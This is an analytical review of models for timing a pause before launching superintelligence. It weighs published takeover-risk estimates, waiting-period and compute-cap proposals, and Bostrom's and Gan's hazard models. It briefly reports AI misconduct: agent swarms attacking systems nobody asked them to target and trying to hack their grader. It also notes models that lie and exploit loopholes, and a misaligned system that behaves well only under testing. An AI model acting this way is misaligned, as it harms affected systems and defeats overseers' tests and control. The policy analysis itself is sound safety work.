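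In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so inexperience was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Repeating the trial with current models would provide better evidence than either argument.

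Some evidence of misuse also comes from outside experiments. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic blocked the activity, though no law required it to. These cases show that the concern is real, but they can't be used to estimate a yearly rate, because nobody knows how many similar projects went unnoticed or how many would have led to an attack.

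Better defence could offset much of this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Strong protection against misuse of the models, combined with laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, lowered the forecast to 0.4 percent, close to the original 0.3. AI may also help defenders directly. Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that it is changing how people build outbreak detection systems. The evidence on defence is weaker, because the forecast assumes that governments and companies adopt the safeguards, and no trial has measured how many outbreaks AI-based detection would stop.

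In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought that rapid AI progress would multiply the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by about five, both by 2050 and by 2100. But the rapid scenario includes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, so part of that increase is transition risk. A model that treated the whole increase as risk from waiting would count the transition risk twice. The slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, is a better guide to the risk during a pause.

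In that slow scenario, the forecasts of 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 imply a rate of about 0.02 percent a year at first, nearly 0.05 percent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.02 percent afterwards. This pattern would fit a world in which dangerous skills spread first and defences catch up later, but it could equally result from forecasters rounding their answers to 1 and 2 percent.

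None of this evidence measures extinction risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between tests of AI models and estimates of real-world danger, and the gap between those tests and extinction risk is wider still. A fivefold rise in epidemics that kill 100,000 people would mean a fivefold rise in extinction risk only if the share of epidemics that could wipe out humanity stayed the same. That share would probably fall if AI mainly helps individuals make known viruses, but it could rise if AI helps people discover new ones. Righetti estimates that adding virus discovery would increase expected deaths from lone attackers from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. The higher figure is only 0.0006 percent of the world's population, and we cannot tell from it how much of the risk comes from an epidemic that nobody would survive.

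## How large is the transition risk, and how fast does delay reduce it?

Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so forecasters lack the kind of historical record they have for wars and epidemics. Every published figure for the danger of a launch, or for the benefit of waiting, is somebody's judgement. A timing model needs both figures as separate inputs, because someone can believe that a launch today would probably end in disaster and still doubt that another year of research would help much.

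### What the published probabilities measure

The models need the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe, but most published probabilities answer some other question.

One of the highest figures for the transition risk, 75 percent, comes from a hypothetical example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that the US government cap it. In the example, assessors see a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed takeoff, the 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. They think the risk could fall to around 40 percent under the cap while the United States stays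 ahead of China. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

The 40 percent corresponds to three leading companies each running an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for about 17 months. If the rules stretched the takeoff period to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to 59 percent. A monthly cap therefore limits the total risk only if the number of months is also limited.

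Gan cites two lower figures. In 2022 Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Samotsvety's forecast runs to 2100, so it includes futures where nobody builds superintelligence this century and futures where people build it after decades of safety work.

Surveys usually ask how risky advanced AI would be if it were built, without specifying a date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey that asked researchers at leading conferences to suppose that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Of those who answered, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their answers exclude futures without advanced AI, but each respondent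 could still assume whatever safety research and regulation they expected by the time it arrived.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also collect personal estimates. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given 10 to 25 percent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Neither estimate separates a takeover by AI from a disaster that people cause with AI, and some of the risk of the second kind belongs in the interim hazard of a timing model.

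According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. His warning is about how soon the danger may arrive, so a planner can't use it to estimate how likely a launch is to fail.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Conditions and policy |
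|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (AI Futures Project's example) | Irreversible AI takeover | 18-month takeoff period | Full speed |
| 40% (same example) | Irreversible AI takeover | Slower takeoff period | Government caps each company's risk |
| 50% (McAleese, 2022) | Existential catastrophe | Immediate launch | Safety knowledge of 2022 |
| 25% (Samotsvety, 2022) | Misaligned AI takeover | By 2100 | Whatever the forecasters expected |
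| 5–10% (survey medians) | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | No date | AI outperforms humans at all tasks |
| 20% (Bengio, 2023) | Catastrophic outcome | No date | None stated |
| 10–25% (Amodei) | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | No date | None stated |

Only McAleese's guess has the form that the models require, and it is four years old.

The best time to launch depends heavily on the assumed transition risk. With base-case progress and a 1 percent yearly risk while waiting, the best wait is about 20 years if the transition risk is 75 percent, ten years if it is 25 percent, and 16 months if it is 10 percent. If it is 5 percent, the best choice is to launch immediately.

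Some of that spread disappears when the estimates refer to the same launch date. Suppose a forecaster expects a launch in ten years, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety improves at the base-case rate until then, that forecast implies a risk of about 72 percent for a launch today, close to the AI Futures Project's figure. The same adjustment raises a survey answer of 10 percent to 29 percent. A planner who entered the original 25 percent as today's risk and let the model reduce it during a delay would count ten years of safety progress twice.

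Earlier launch dates should therefore have raised these older risk forecasts. In August 2026, AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for AI that fully automates coding fell between 2027 and 2030. Anyone who estimated a low risk in 2022 because they expected decades of preparation now has a reason to raise their estimate.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their systems and whether they hold back a model that looks wrong. His objection also applies to the timing models, because the transition risk depends on policy as well as on the launch date. A planner therefore needs a separate figure for each policy. An average of the 75 and 40 percent figures would describe neither policy. The base case's 20 percent lies within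 the range of published estimates, but they give no reason to prefer it to 10 or 50 percent.

### How fast does safety improve?

Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the transition risk. A direct measurement would require launching superintelligence many times, after different amounts of preparation, and recording how often catastrophe followed, so people use proxies.

Computing power is the easiest proxy to check. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they use their chips and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable and 4 percent for other research, including safety. Their reallocation would cut the first share to 19 percent and raise the second to 11 percent. However, these shares measure effort, and results may grow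 much more slowly. Gan assumes that a lab with twenty times as much computing power for safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

The faults of current models are a second kind of evidence. Scher and colleagues note that users can still trick leading models into producing what their developers try to prevent, and that models still lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks. If developers cannot fix these problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones before superintelligence arrives. This supports a pessimistic view of current progress, but it doesn't show how fast delay reduces the transition risk. Even if such faults became half as common, nobody would know how many percentage points the risk had fallen as a result.

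Several writers have directly guessed the effect of delay on transition risk. The next table converts their guesses into yearly rates of decline and applies each rate to the same case, with a transition risk of 20 percent today and a risk while waiting of 1 percent a year.

| Judgement | Yearly fall | Best delay | Total risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese: from 50% to 49% in a year | 2% | none | 20% |
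| Base case | 10% | 8 years | 15.6% |
| Greenblatt: a well-timed two-year pause halves the risk | 29% | 6 years | 8.2% |
| AI Futures Project's example: from 75% to 40%, using about a year's lead | 47% | 4 years | 5.5% |

The last rate is probably too high for delay alone. Gan credits the whole improvement in that example to a year's pause and derives from it a fall of 8.3 percent a month in all later hazard. But besides slowing companies down, the government's cap gives them reasons to withdraw a model that misbehaves, choose safer designs and pay for closer monitoring, and some of these measures would lower the risk without any extra time.

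If the example were accurate, a year of delay under those rules would raise the chance of a successful transition from 25 to 60 percent. The year would be worthwhile even if it carried a 58 percent risk of some other catastrophe. Barnett, by contrast, would expect almost no gain from a year's pause, and no measurement rules out either view.

### A year or two, or many years

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure, if developers spend the time on alignment. Amodei had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to hack the program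 that graded their work. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He saw little sense in a pause when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

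In his second essay, published in November, Amodei adds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

The AI Futures Project responded the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI does much of the safety work, a plan Lifland calls nebulous. Reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon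 as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or edit the numbers to give it better goals. They also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, studying today's models could seem productive but would leave the most dangerous problems unsolved.

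Other critics think Amodei has not made his case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts, without much argument, that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough, though Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not slow down. The comparison leaves out learning. Slowing down would help if the fog were gradually clearing, and Amodei expects safety research to make the dangers easier to see.

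The two sides disagree partly because they are aiming for different levels of risk. Suppose the risk starts at 75 percent and falls by 47 percent a year, the fastest rate in the table. After two years it would be 21 percent, which is much lower but still far from very low. Getting below 1 percent would take about seven years, or 41 years at the base-case rate. Someone who starts from 10 percent and accepts the fastest rate would reach 3 percent in two years. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree on what fraction of the risk a year of research removes and still want very different delays.

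They also disagree about whether lessons from current models will apply to superintelligence, and neither has offered a calculation. Amodei gives no probability for before or after his extra year or two, and Lifland does not derive "many years" from any measured rate. If safety methods developed on one generation of models kept working on the next without major changes, Amodei's optimism would look more reasonable. If each generation needed new methods, an extra year or two would probably not be enough.

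### The delay from a 60-day wait

The length of a restriction can differ greatly from the delay it causes. Amodei proposes that after training a significantly more capable model, a company should wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Häggström roughly estimated the total delay the 14-day wait would produce. If an AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, and all progress stops during each generation's 14-day wait, the delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions optimistic.

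Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, dropped the assumption that progress stops. They used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the takeoff model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the best AI that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest one.

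A simplified calculation shows why the delay is longer than the wait. Suppose that better models double the speed of research every six months. Research with a 60-day-old model runs at about 80 percent of full speed, so work that would have taken 18 months takes almost 23. With a 14-day-old model, research runs at 95 percent of full speed and the same work takes about 19 months. These small losses accumulate because the older model slows research throughout the takeoff period.

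Lifland reports similar results for a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Lifland also gives a separate figure for a delay to pretraining, the first large stage of building a model.

| Measure | Delay to AI that can do nearly all expert or white-collar work, or to superintelligence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days; about 4 weeks | Gould and Bostock; Lifland |
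| 60-day wait | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year, to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

Postponing one pretraining run for six weeks achieves almost nothing because all other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and describes the results for waiting periods as medians of very wide ranges. Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock is weak confirmation, since both used the AI Futures Project's modelling.

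Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not produce the delay of a year or two that he hopes for. In their results, as the wait lengthens from 14 to 60 days, each extra day adds about two days of delay. If that rate held beyond 60 days, a year's delay would require a wait of roughly six months. Amodei's plan allows an agency to extend the wait substantially, but he has not said by how much. Larsen and Dean think even the year's delay from their own proposal would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more lasting policy.

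In the base case, a delay of 126 days would lower the transition risk from 20 to 19.3 percent, and a delay of 37 days would lower it by 0.2 percentage points. These figures may understate the benefit of a waiting period, because they reflect only the delay it causes. Under a 60-day rule, every new model would also spend 60 days in testing before it helped to build its successor. Lifland and colleagues add that using only older models for research delays when an AI could sabotage that research or make the next model loyal to itself.

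The details of the rule affect how useful the testing is. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the wait start when a developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models emerge only over long tasks or in large groups of agents. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes requiring a company to release each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build another. Outsiders could then look for faults too, but the public would face any danger the company had missed. Nobody has estimated how much either version would lower the transition risk.

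### Why extra time may buy little safety

Amodei's argument about 2023 raises a problem for his view of 2026. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about today's, then today's may be too weak for them to learn much about superintelligence. He would presumably answer that the worrying behaviour has now appeared, so researchers can study actual deception and cheating. That makes it likely that some of what they learn will apply to superintelligence, but it doesn't show how much. If only half of each year's learning carried over, the transition risk in the base case would fall by about 5 percent a year, and with a 1 percent yearly risk while waiting, even the best-timed delay would barely lower total risk.

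Some restrictions would also slow development mostly at an unhelpful stage. Lifland and colleagues point out that a fixed limit on computing power for capability research slows development mainly while AI is relatively weak. They would rather have the extra time later, when AI is more capable, because moving too fast is more dangerous then and the AI could help with alignment.

Safety work might slow down during a pause. The simplest pause that Lifland and colleagues describe would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for safety experiments. Gan assumes a lab in this position would learn at half its usual speed, mostly from observing models already in use.

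Reserving computing power for safety solves only part of this problem. Lifland and colleagues suggest reserving at least 25 percent and requiring companies to publish the results, so that nobody could secretly use the reserved computing power to gain an advantage. But a company that must publish its experiments may keep its best code and methods out of them, which would make the findings less informative about its most advanced systems. They therefore suggest starting at about 5 percent and letting auditors approve exceptions.

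A strict treaty would also narrow the research. Scher and colleagues drafted one that prohibits training above a set amount of computation, a limit that many near-frontier models of 2025 already exceeded. Safety researchers could still study existing models, but they could not train larger ones to test whether their methods still worked. If the main uncertainty is whether methods transfer between generations of models, the treaty would remove the most direct way to test this, although it would also prevent the dangerous experiments.

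Finally, chips that companies do not use for capability research during a pause remain available afterwards. Lifland and colleagues call them "dry tinder" and warn that they could fuel a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Untried improvements to algorithms can also accumulate if training stops, which is partly why annawang would let companies continue training during the waiting period.

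Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a one-year pause, a lab that returned to its usual division of chips would therefore start with research twice as fast. It would complete the 18-month takeoff in about 11 months, so the pause would delay superintelligence by only about five months, and people would have less time to react during the most dangerous part.

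Keeping some restrictions after the pause could prevent that acceleration. With four times as much computing power, the lab could follow its original 18-month schedule using an eighth of its chips for capability research instead of half. This would preserve the full year's delay and free chips for safety research.

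## Should a pause come before or after AI becomes dangerous?

A year's delay could mean pausing AI development now, or continuing at full speed and pausing just before launch. In the models so far the two are equivalent, because research lowers the transition risk at the same rate whatever AI systems exist. Two 2026 models without that assumption lead to different conclusions. In Bostrom's multiphase model, it is better to develop quickly and pause at the end, when researchers can study the system they are about to launch. In Gan's model, the intermediate systems are already dangerous, so a pause has to come before the most capable ones exist.

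### A burst of progress at the end

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system that they could launch as superintelligence. Researchers can study only its weaker predecessors during this time, and they do not know which algorithms will matter in the end, so he expects moderate safety progress. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and launching it. He expects progress in Phase 2 to start fast and then slow down in four stages:

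- In stage 2a, which lasts weeks or months, progress is very rapid. Researchers can probe the real system, raise its capabilities gradually and add ways to oversee it.
- In stage 2b, which lasts about a year, progress is still fast. The easiest problems are gone, but advanced AI tools help with the rest.
- In stage 2c, progress drops back to roughly its Phase 1 speed for several years.
- In stage 2d, only very slow progress remains, from fundamental research or entirely new designs, and this continues indefinitely.

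The waiting rule explains why this pattern favours short pauses. The faster research lowers the risk, the lower the launch threshold, so during the first burst even a small remaining risk justifies waiting. When a stage ends and research slows, the threshold jumps, often above the remaining risk, so the best launch date tends to fall at the end of a stage.

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose the transition risk falls at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months, 50 percent a year for the next twelve months, 10 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. Waiting is worthwhile while the risk is above a threshold that depends on how fast it is falling. With a death rate of 2.5 percent a year and no discounting, Bostrom's single-phase formula gives a threshold of 1 percent in the first stage, 3.4 percent in the second and 18.6 percent in the third. A risk that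 starts at 20 percent falls to 11.2 percent after three months and 5.6 percent after fifteen. The best pause is therefore fifteen months, because 5.6 percent is still above the second threshold but far below the third.

| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause at a 2.5% death rate | Risk at launch | Best pause at a 0.75% death rate | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% | 3 months | 0.6% |
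| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% | 15 months | 1.4% |
| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 15 months | 14.1% | 6.3 years | 8.3% |
| 80% | 3 years | 18.6% | 6.3 years | 13.3% |

With steady progress of 10 percent a year and a 20 percent risk, the best wait was eight months at the higher death rate and eleven years at the lower one. With a burst of progress followed by slower research, it is fifteen months at both. Waiting for the burst is worthwhile at either death rate, but waiting longer for the slower research is not, although this is a close call at the lower rate. On the impersonal standard, with an interim hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best pause is about six years, compared with 29 years under steady progress.

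Bostrom ran eight scenarios in which a system that could be launched first exists after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. He discounted the future at 3 percent a year and assumed that life after a successful launch would be twice as good and that extra years of life have diminishing value. For a wide range of risks and rates of progress, the best pause lasted months or a few years.

Bostrom then let the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. In many cases it was best to reach Phase 2 sooner than developers would by default, because a year of waiting improves safety more in Phase 2. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system would arrive after five years by default, but the best plan was to launch it after 1.3 years.

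The advice to pause before launch holds on both standards of value, but the advice to hurry beforehand depends on the standard. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today, and developers could either have the system now or spend five years in Phase 1 while the risk falls by a tenth each year. With the rates above and a 2.5 percent death rate, a person alive today has a life expectancy of about 1,280 years if the system comes now and about 1,160 if developers take the slower route. At a death rate of 0.75 percent, having the system now adds only about 13 years compared with the slower route. On the impersonal standard, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the slower route is better because it lowers the total risk from 3.9 percent to 3.1 percent.

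Nobody has observed the burst that these results depend on. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, and Amodei similarly argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught them little. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only once a system is too capable for people to recover from a failure. In that case, Phase 2 would begin with newly discovered problems, and a plan that had hurried through Phase 1 would leave researchers to solve them all during the pause.

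Bostrom adds a political reason not to pause too early. If an early pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again later, when a pause would do more good.

### If the pause itself becomes more dangerous

Bostrom also considers what happens if the death rate changes when Phase 2 begins, instead of staying constant until the launch. Systems close to superintelligence might help people make new biological weapons, run huge swarms of armed drones or destabilise politics, and the prospect of superintelligence might provoke a major war. The same systems might also speed up medicine, but new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He concludes that a sudden large change in the death rate would more likely be a rise than a fall.

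In his pessimistic version, the death rate doubles to 5 percent a year. This shortens the best pause only modestly, from fifteen months to twelve in the example above with a 20 percent risk. Even at that rate, three months of waiting adds little risk compared with what a burst of research removes by nearly halving the transition risk.

In the optimistic version, a medical breakthrough cuts the death rate to 1/1,400 a year, the rate he assumes after a successful launch. The only real loss from waiting would then be that the better life after the launch starts later, and how much this matters depends on the discount rate. If the risk is 50 percent when the system first exists and life after the launch is twice as good, the best pause without the breakthrough is fifteen months. With it, the best pause is a little over three years at a discount rate of 3 percent, and a little over six at 1.5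 percent.

Bostrom's own results are similar. The pause grows noticeably longer only for people with a low discount rate, and mostly when the risk is still high after the fast stages. He points out that even if nobody died, people should still launch superintelligence eventually, as long as they discount the future, expect a better life afterwards and keep making the system safer.

### Letting test results choose the date

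A fixed pause makes sense only if people know the risk they started with, and in Bostrom's last model they don't. When the system first exists, its transition risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Research lowers the true risk in the same stages as before, and the system takes a safety test each time research has cut that risk by another fifth. A system with a 40 percent risk fails a test 40 percent of the time.

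The seven values average 50 percent. By the first test, research has cut each of them by a fifth, which lowers the average to 40 percent. A safe system is more likely to pass, so a pass shifts belief towards the lower values and reduces the expected risk from 40 to 24 percent. A failure instead raises it from 40 to 64 percent. After two passes in a row, the expected risk is 13 percent, compared with 32 percent from research alone.

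The best plan is now a rule for deciding after each test result whether to launch or keep working, rather than a fixed launch date. People following it launch early if the tests keep going well and wait longer otherwise. In most of Bostrom's cases the expected delay is short but greater than zero, and the launch usually comes within a year or two unless the system started out very risky. Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario by letting people launch sooner or at a lower risk.

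The improvements look small in percentage terms. Bostrom attributes this to the tests he assumed, which are infrequent and rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The tests also become rarer as the pause goes on, because they depend on making the system safer, and that gets slower. At the illustrative rates above, cutting the risk by a fifth takes five weeks in the first stage, four months in the second and two years in the third. A long pause would therefore produce little new information unless researchers found tests that did not depend on safety progress.

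The model also assumes that test results reflect the real danger. If a misaligned system behaved well whenever researchers tested it, passing the tests would make people more confident without making the launch any safer. The tests also help only if those in charge are willing to act on a bad result, a condition Bostrom calls crucial.

### When AI is dangerous before the launch

Gan's model covers only the takeoff period, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. It uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning an irreversible AI takeover.

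The model applies the distinction between state risk and step risk to AI development. State hazard comes from having a system in use, because each month gives it more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. A slowdown therefore adds state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

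Safety research lowers both kinds of hazard in the same proportion. If h is the state hazard per month, k the step hazard per unit of capability and S the stock of safety knowledge, the total hazard in a given month is

(h + k × speed of advance) × exp(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the hazard of everything that follows.

In the scenario, state and step hazard are equal at full speed, and both rise steeply with capability. The total hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, a rate that would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within one month. Progress is slow at first and then very fast, because computing power keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. As a result, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

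### The value of a month's pause

To see whether a month's pause is worthwhile, let A be the total hazard over the rest of the takeoff period. Let m be the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, and let w be the hazard while development is paused, which is the current system's state hazard after allowing for existing safety knowledge. Suppose that after the pause, development follows the same path it would have taken, a month late.

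The extra knowledge multiplies all later hazard by exp(−m), which is about 1 − m when m is small. The pause therefore removes about mA of future hazard. In the meantime it adds w. The net saving per month is

mA − w.

At the start of the takeoff period, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, since 1 − exp(−1.386) = 0.75. Gan sets m at 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and w is only 0.002. The value of a month is then 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117. A one-month pause lowers the probability from 75 to about 72 percent.

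A twelve-month pause reduces the hazard by less than twelve times as much as a one-month pause, because each month of research acts on a hazard that earlier months have already reduced. A year of research adds 1.03 to the stock of knowledge, which multiplies later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018, bringing the total hazard to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

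The fall from 75 to 40 percent is an input to the model, not a finding. Gan chose m so that a year-long pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, would produce the 40 percent figure in the AI Futures Project's example. Everything else in the scenario depends on that choice.

An early pause would still help if m were far below 0.086. At the start, mA exceeds w as long as m is above 0.0017, so a month's pause would lower the risk slightly even if research were fifty times less productive. Dangers from outside AI also make little difference, since counting ordinary deaths at Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent a year would add only about 0.002 to the monthly risk of waiting.

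The balance changes later in the takeoff period. The next table applies Gan's formulas to a short pause at the usual level of safety research.

| Month when the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard removed per month (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
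| 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

Pausing stops reducing the total hazard at month 15.9 of 18. About two thirds of the hazard is ahead at that point, so safety research could still remove much of it. But a month with the current system is by then more than thirty times as dangerous as it was at the start, and it adds more hazard than a month of research removes.

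Redirecting the lab's computing power changes this date only slightly. If the lab gives safety researchers the chips it had used to make AI more capable, they learn 2.16 times as fast and a pause is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its chips to serve customers, they learn at half the usual speed and a pause is worthwhile only until month 14.8. The date depends more on how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. If a year of research cut later hazard by only a tenth, as in the base case, and the hazard at full speed stayed the same, a pause would be worthwhile only until about month 10.

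### The best time for a year-long pause

Gan asks when a single twelve-month pause should begin. During the pause, all the computing power previously used to make AI more capable goes to safety research. The lab then follows its original path a year late. If productivity stays constant and early knowledge keeps its full value, the pause should start immediately. The probability of catastrophe is then 15 percent, much lower than 40 percent, because the researchers have more chips and learn over twice as fast.

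A later pause could be better if more capable AI makes safety research more productive, which is Bostrom's argument, or if knowledge about early systems loses its value as AI changes. In the next table, research productivity either stays constant or triples by the end of the takeoff period, and a lesson from the first system keeps either all or half of its value by then.

| Productivity at the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best start | Catastrophe probability if the pause starts at once | Probability with the best start |
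|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | immediately | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | immediately | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Only the combination of the two makes a real difference, moving the best start for the pause to month 9.2. Even then, the better timing lowers the risk by just three percentage points, while pausing at all lowers it by 45 or more. In a slower takeoff of 36 months, the same combination puts the best start at month 26, and good timing lowers the risk by about six points. A planner in Gan's scenario who is unsure how productive research is would lose little by pausing early, but could lose a great deal by waiting until the last few months.

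The best time to pause also depends on how long the pause lasts. A year of research at the start already removes 89 percent of later hazard, so higher productivity can add little. It can improve a brief pause much more. If productivity triples, all knowledge survives and safety staffing stays at its usual level, the formula mA − w puts the best start for a very short pause at about month 11, when a month of pausing saves 0.129 instead of 0.117. This result is closer to Bostrom's advice to keep moving and stop briefly later.

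None of these dates depends on the disputed 75 percent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent and the hazard kept the same shape, A and w would shrink in the same proportion. The best date to start a pause would not change, but the pause would save less.

Because computing power keeps growing during a pause, a lab that then went back to its usual division of chips would advance faster than before. In Gan's model this acceleration helps, because the lab spends fewer months at each dangerous level. A year-long pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, whereas one that starts in month 15 raises it by almost eight. The model assumes that the risk of each advance does not depend on speed. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, the benefit disappears.

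### Pausing under a monthly limit on risk

Gan's paper is mainly about whether a government can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no stage of AI development by more than twelve months. The cap in the scenario is about 0.049 a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies. Development at full speed would exceed it from month 13 onwards.

A ceiling can rule out the pause that would otherwise be best. If productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost, a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month allows only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. Too little useful knowledge from an earlier pause would survive to protect the final systems, and a later pause would begin after development had already exceeded the ceiling. No start date works under the stricter ceiling of 0.049. Even a pause that began immediately would have to last almost three years.

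One plan can keep both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan's fitted value. Under this plan, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then repeats the original path with an eighth of its chips and uses the rest for safety. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at 0.69 times the fitted value and 2 percent at the fitted value itself. Below 0.57 times the fitted value, no plan can keep both promises. Customers would receive no AI services for thirty months, so they would lose 13 percent of the value of those services over five years.

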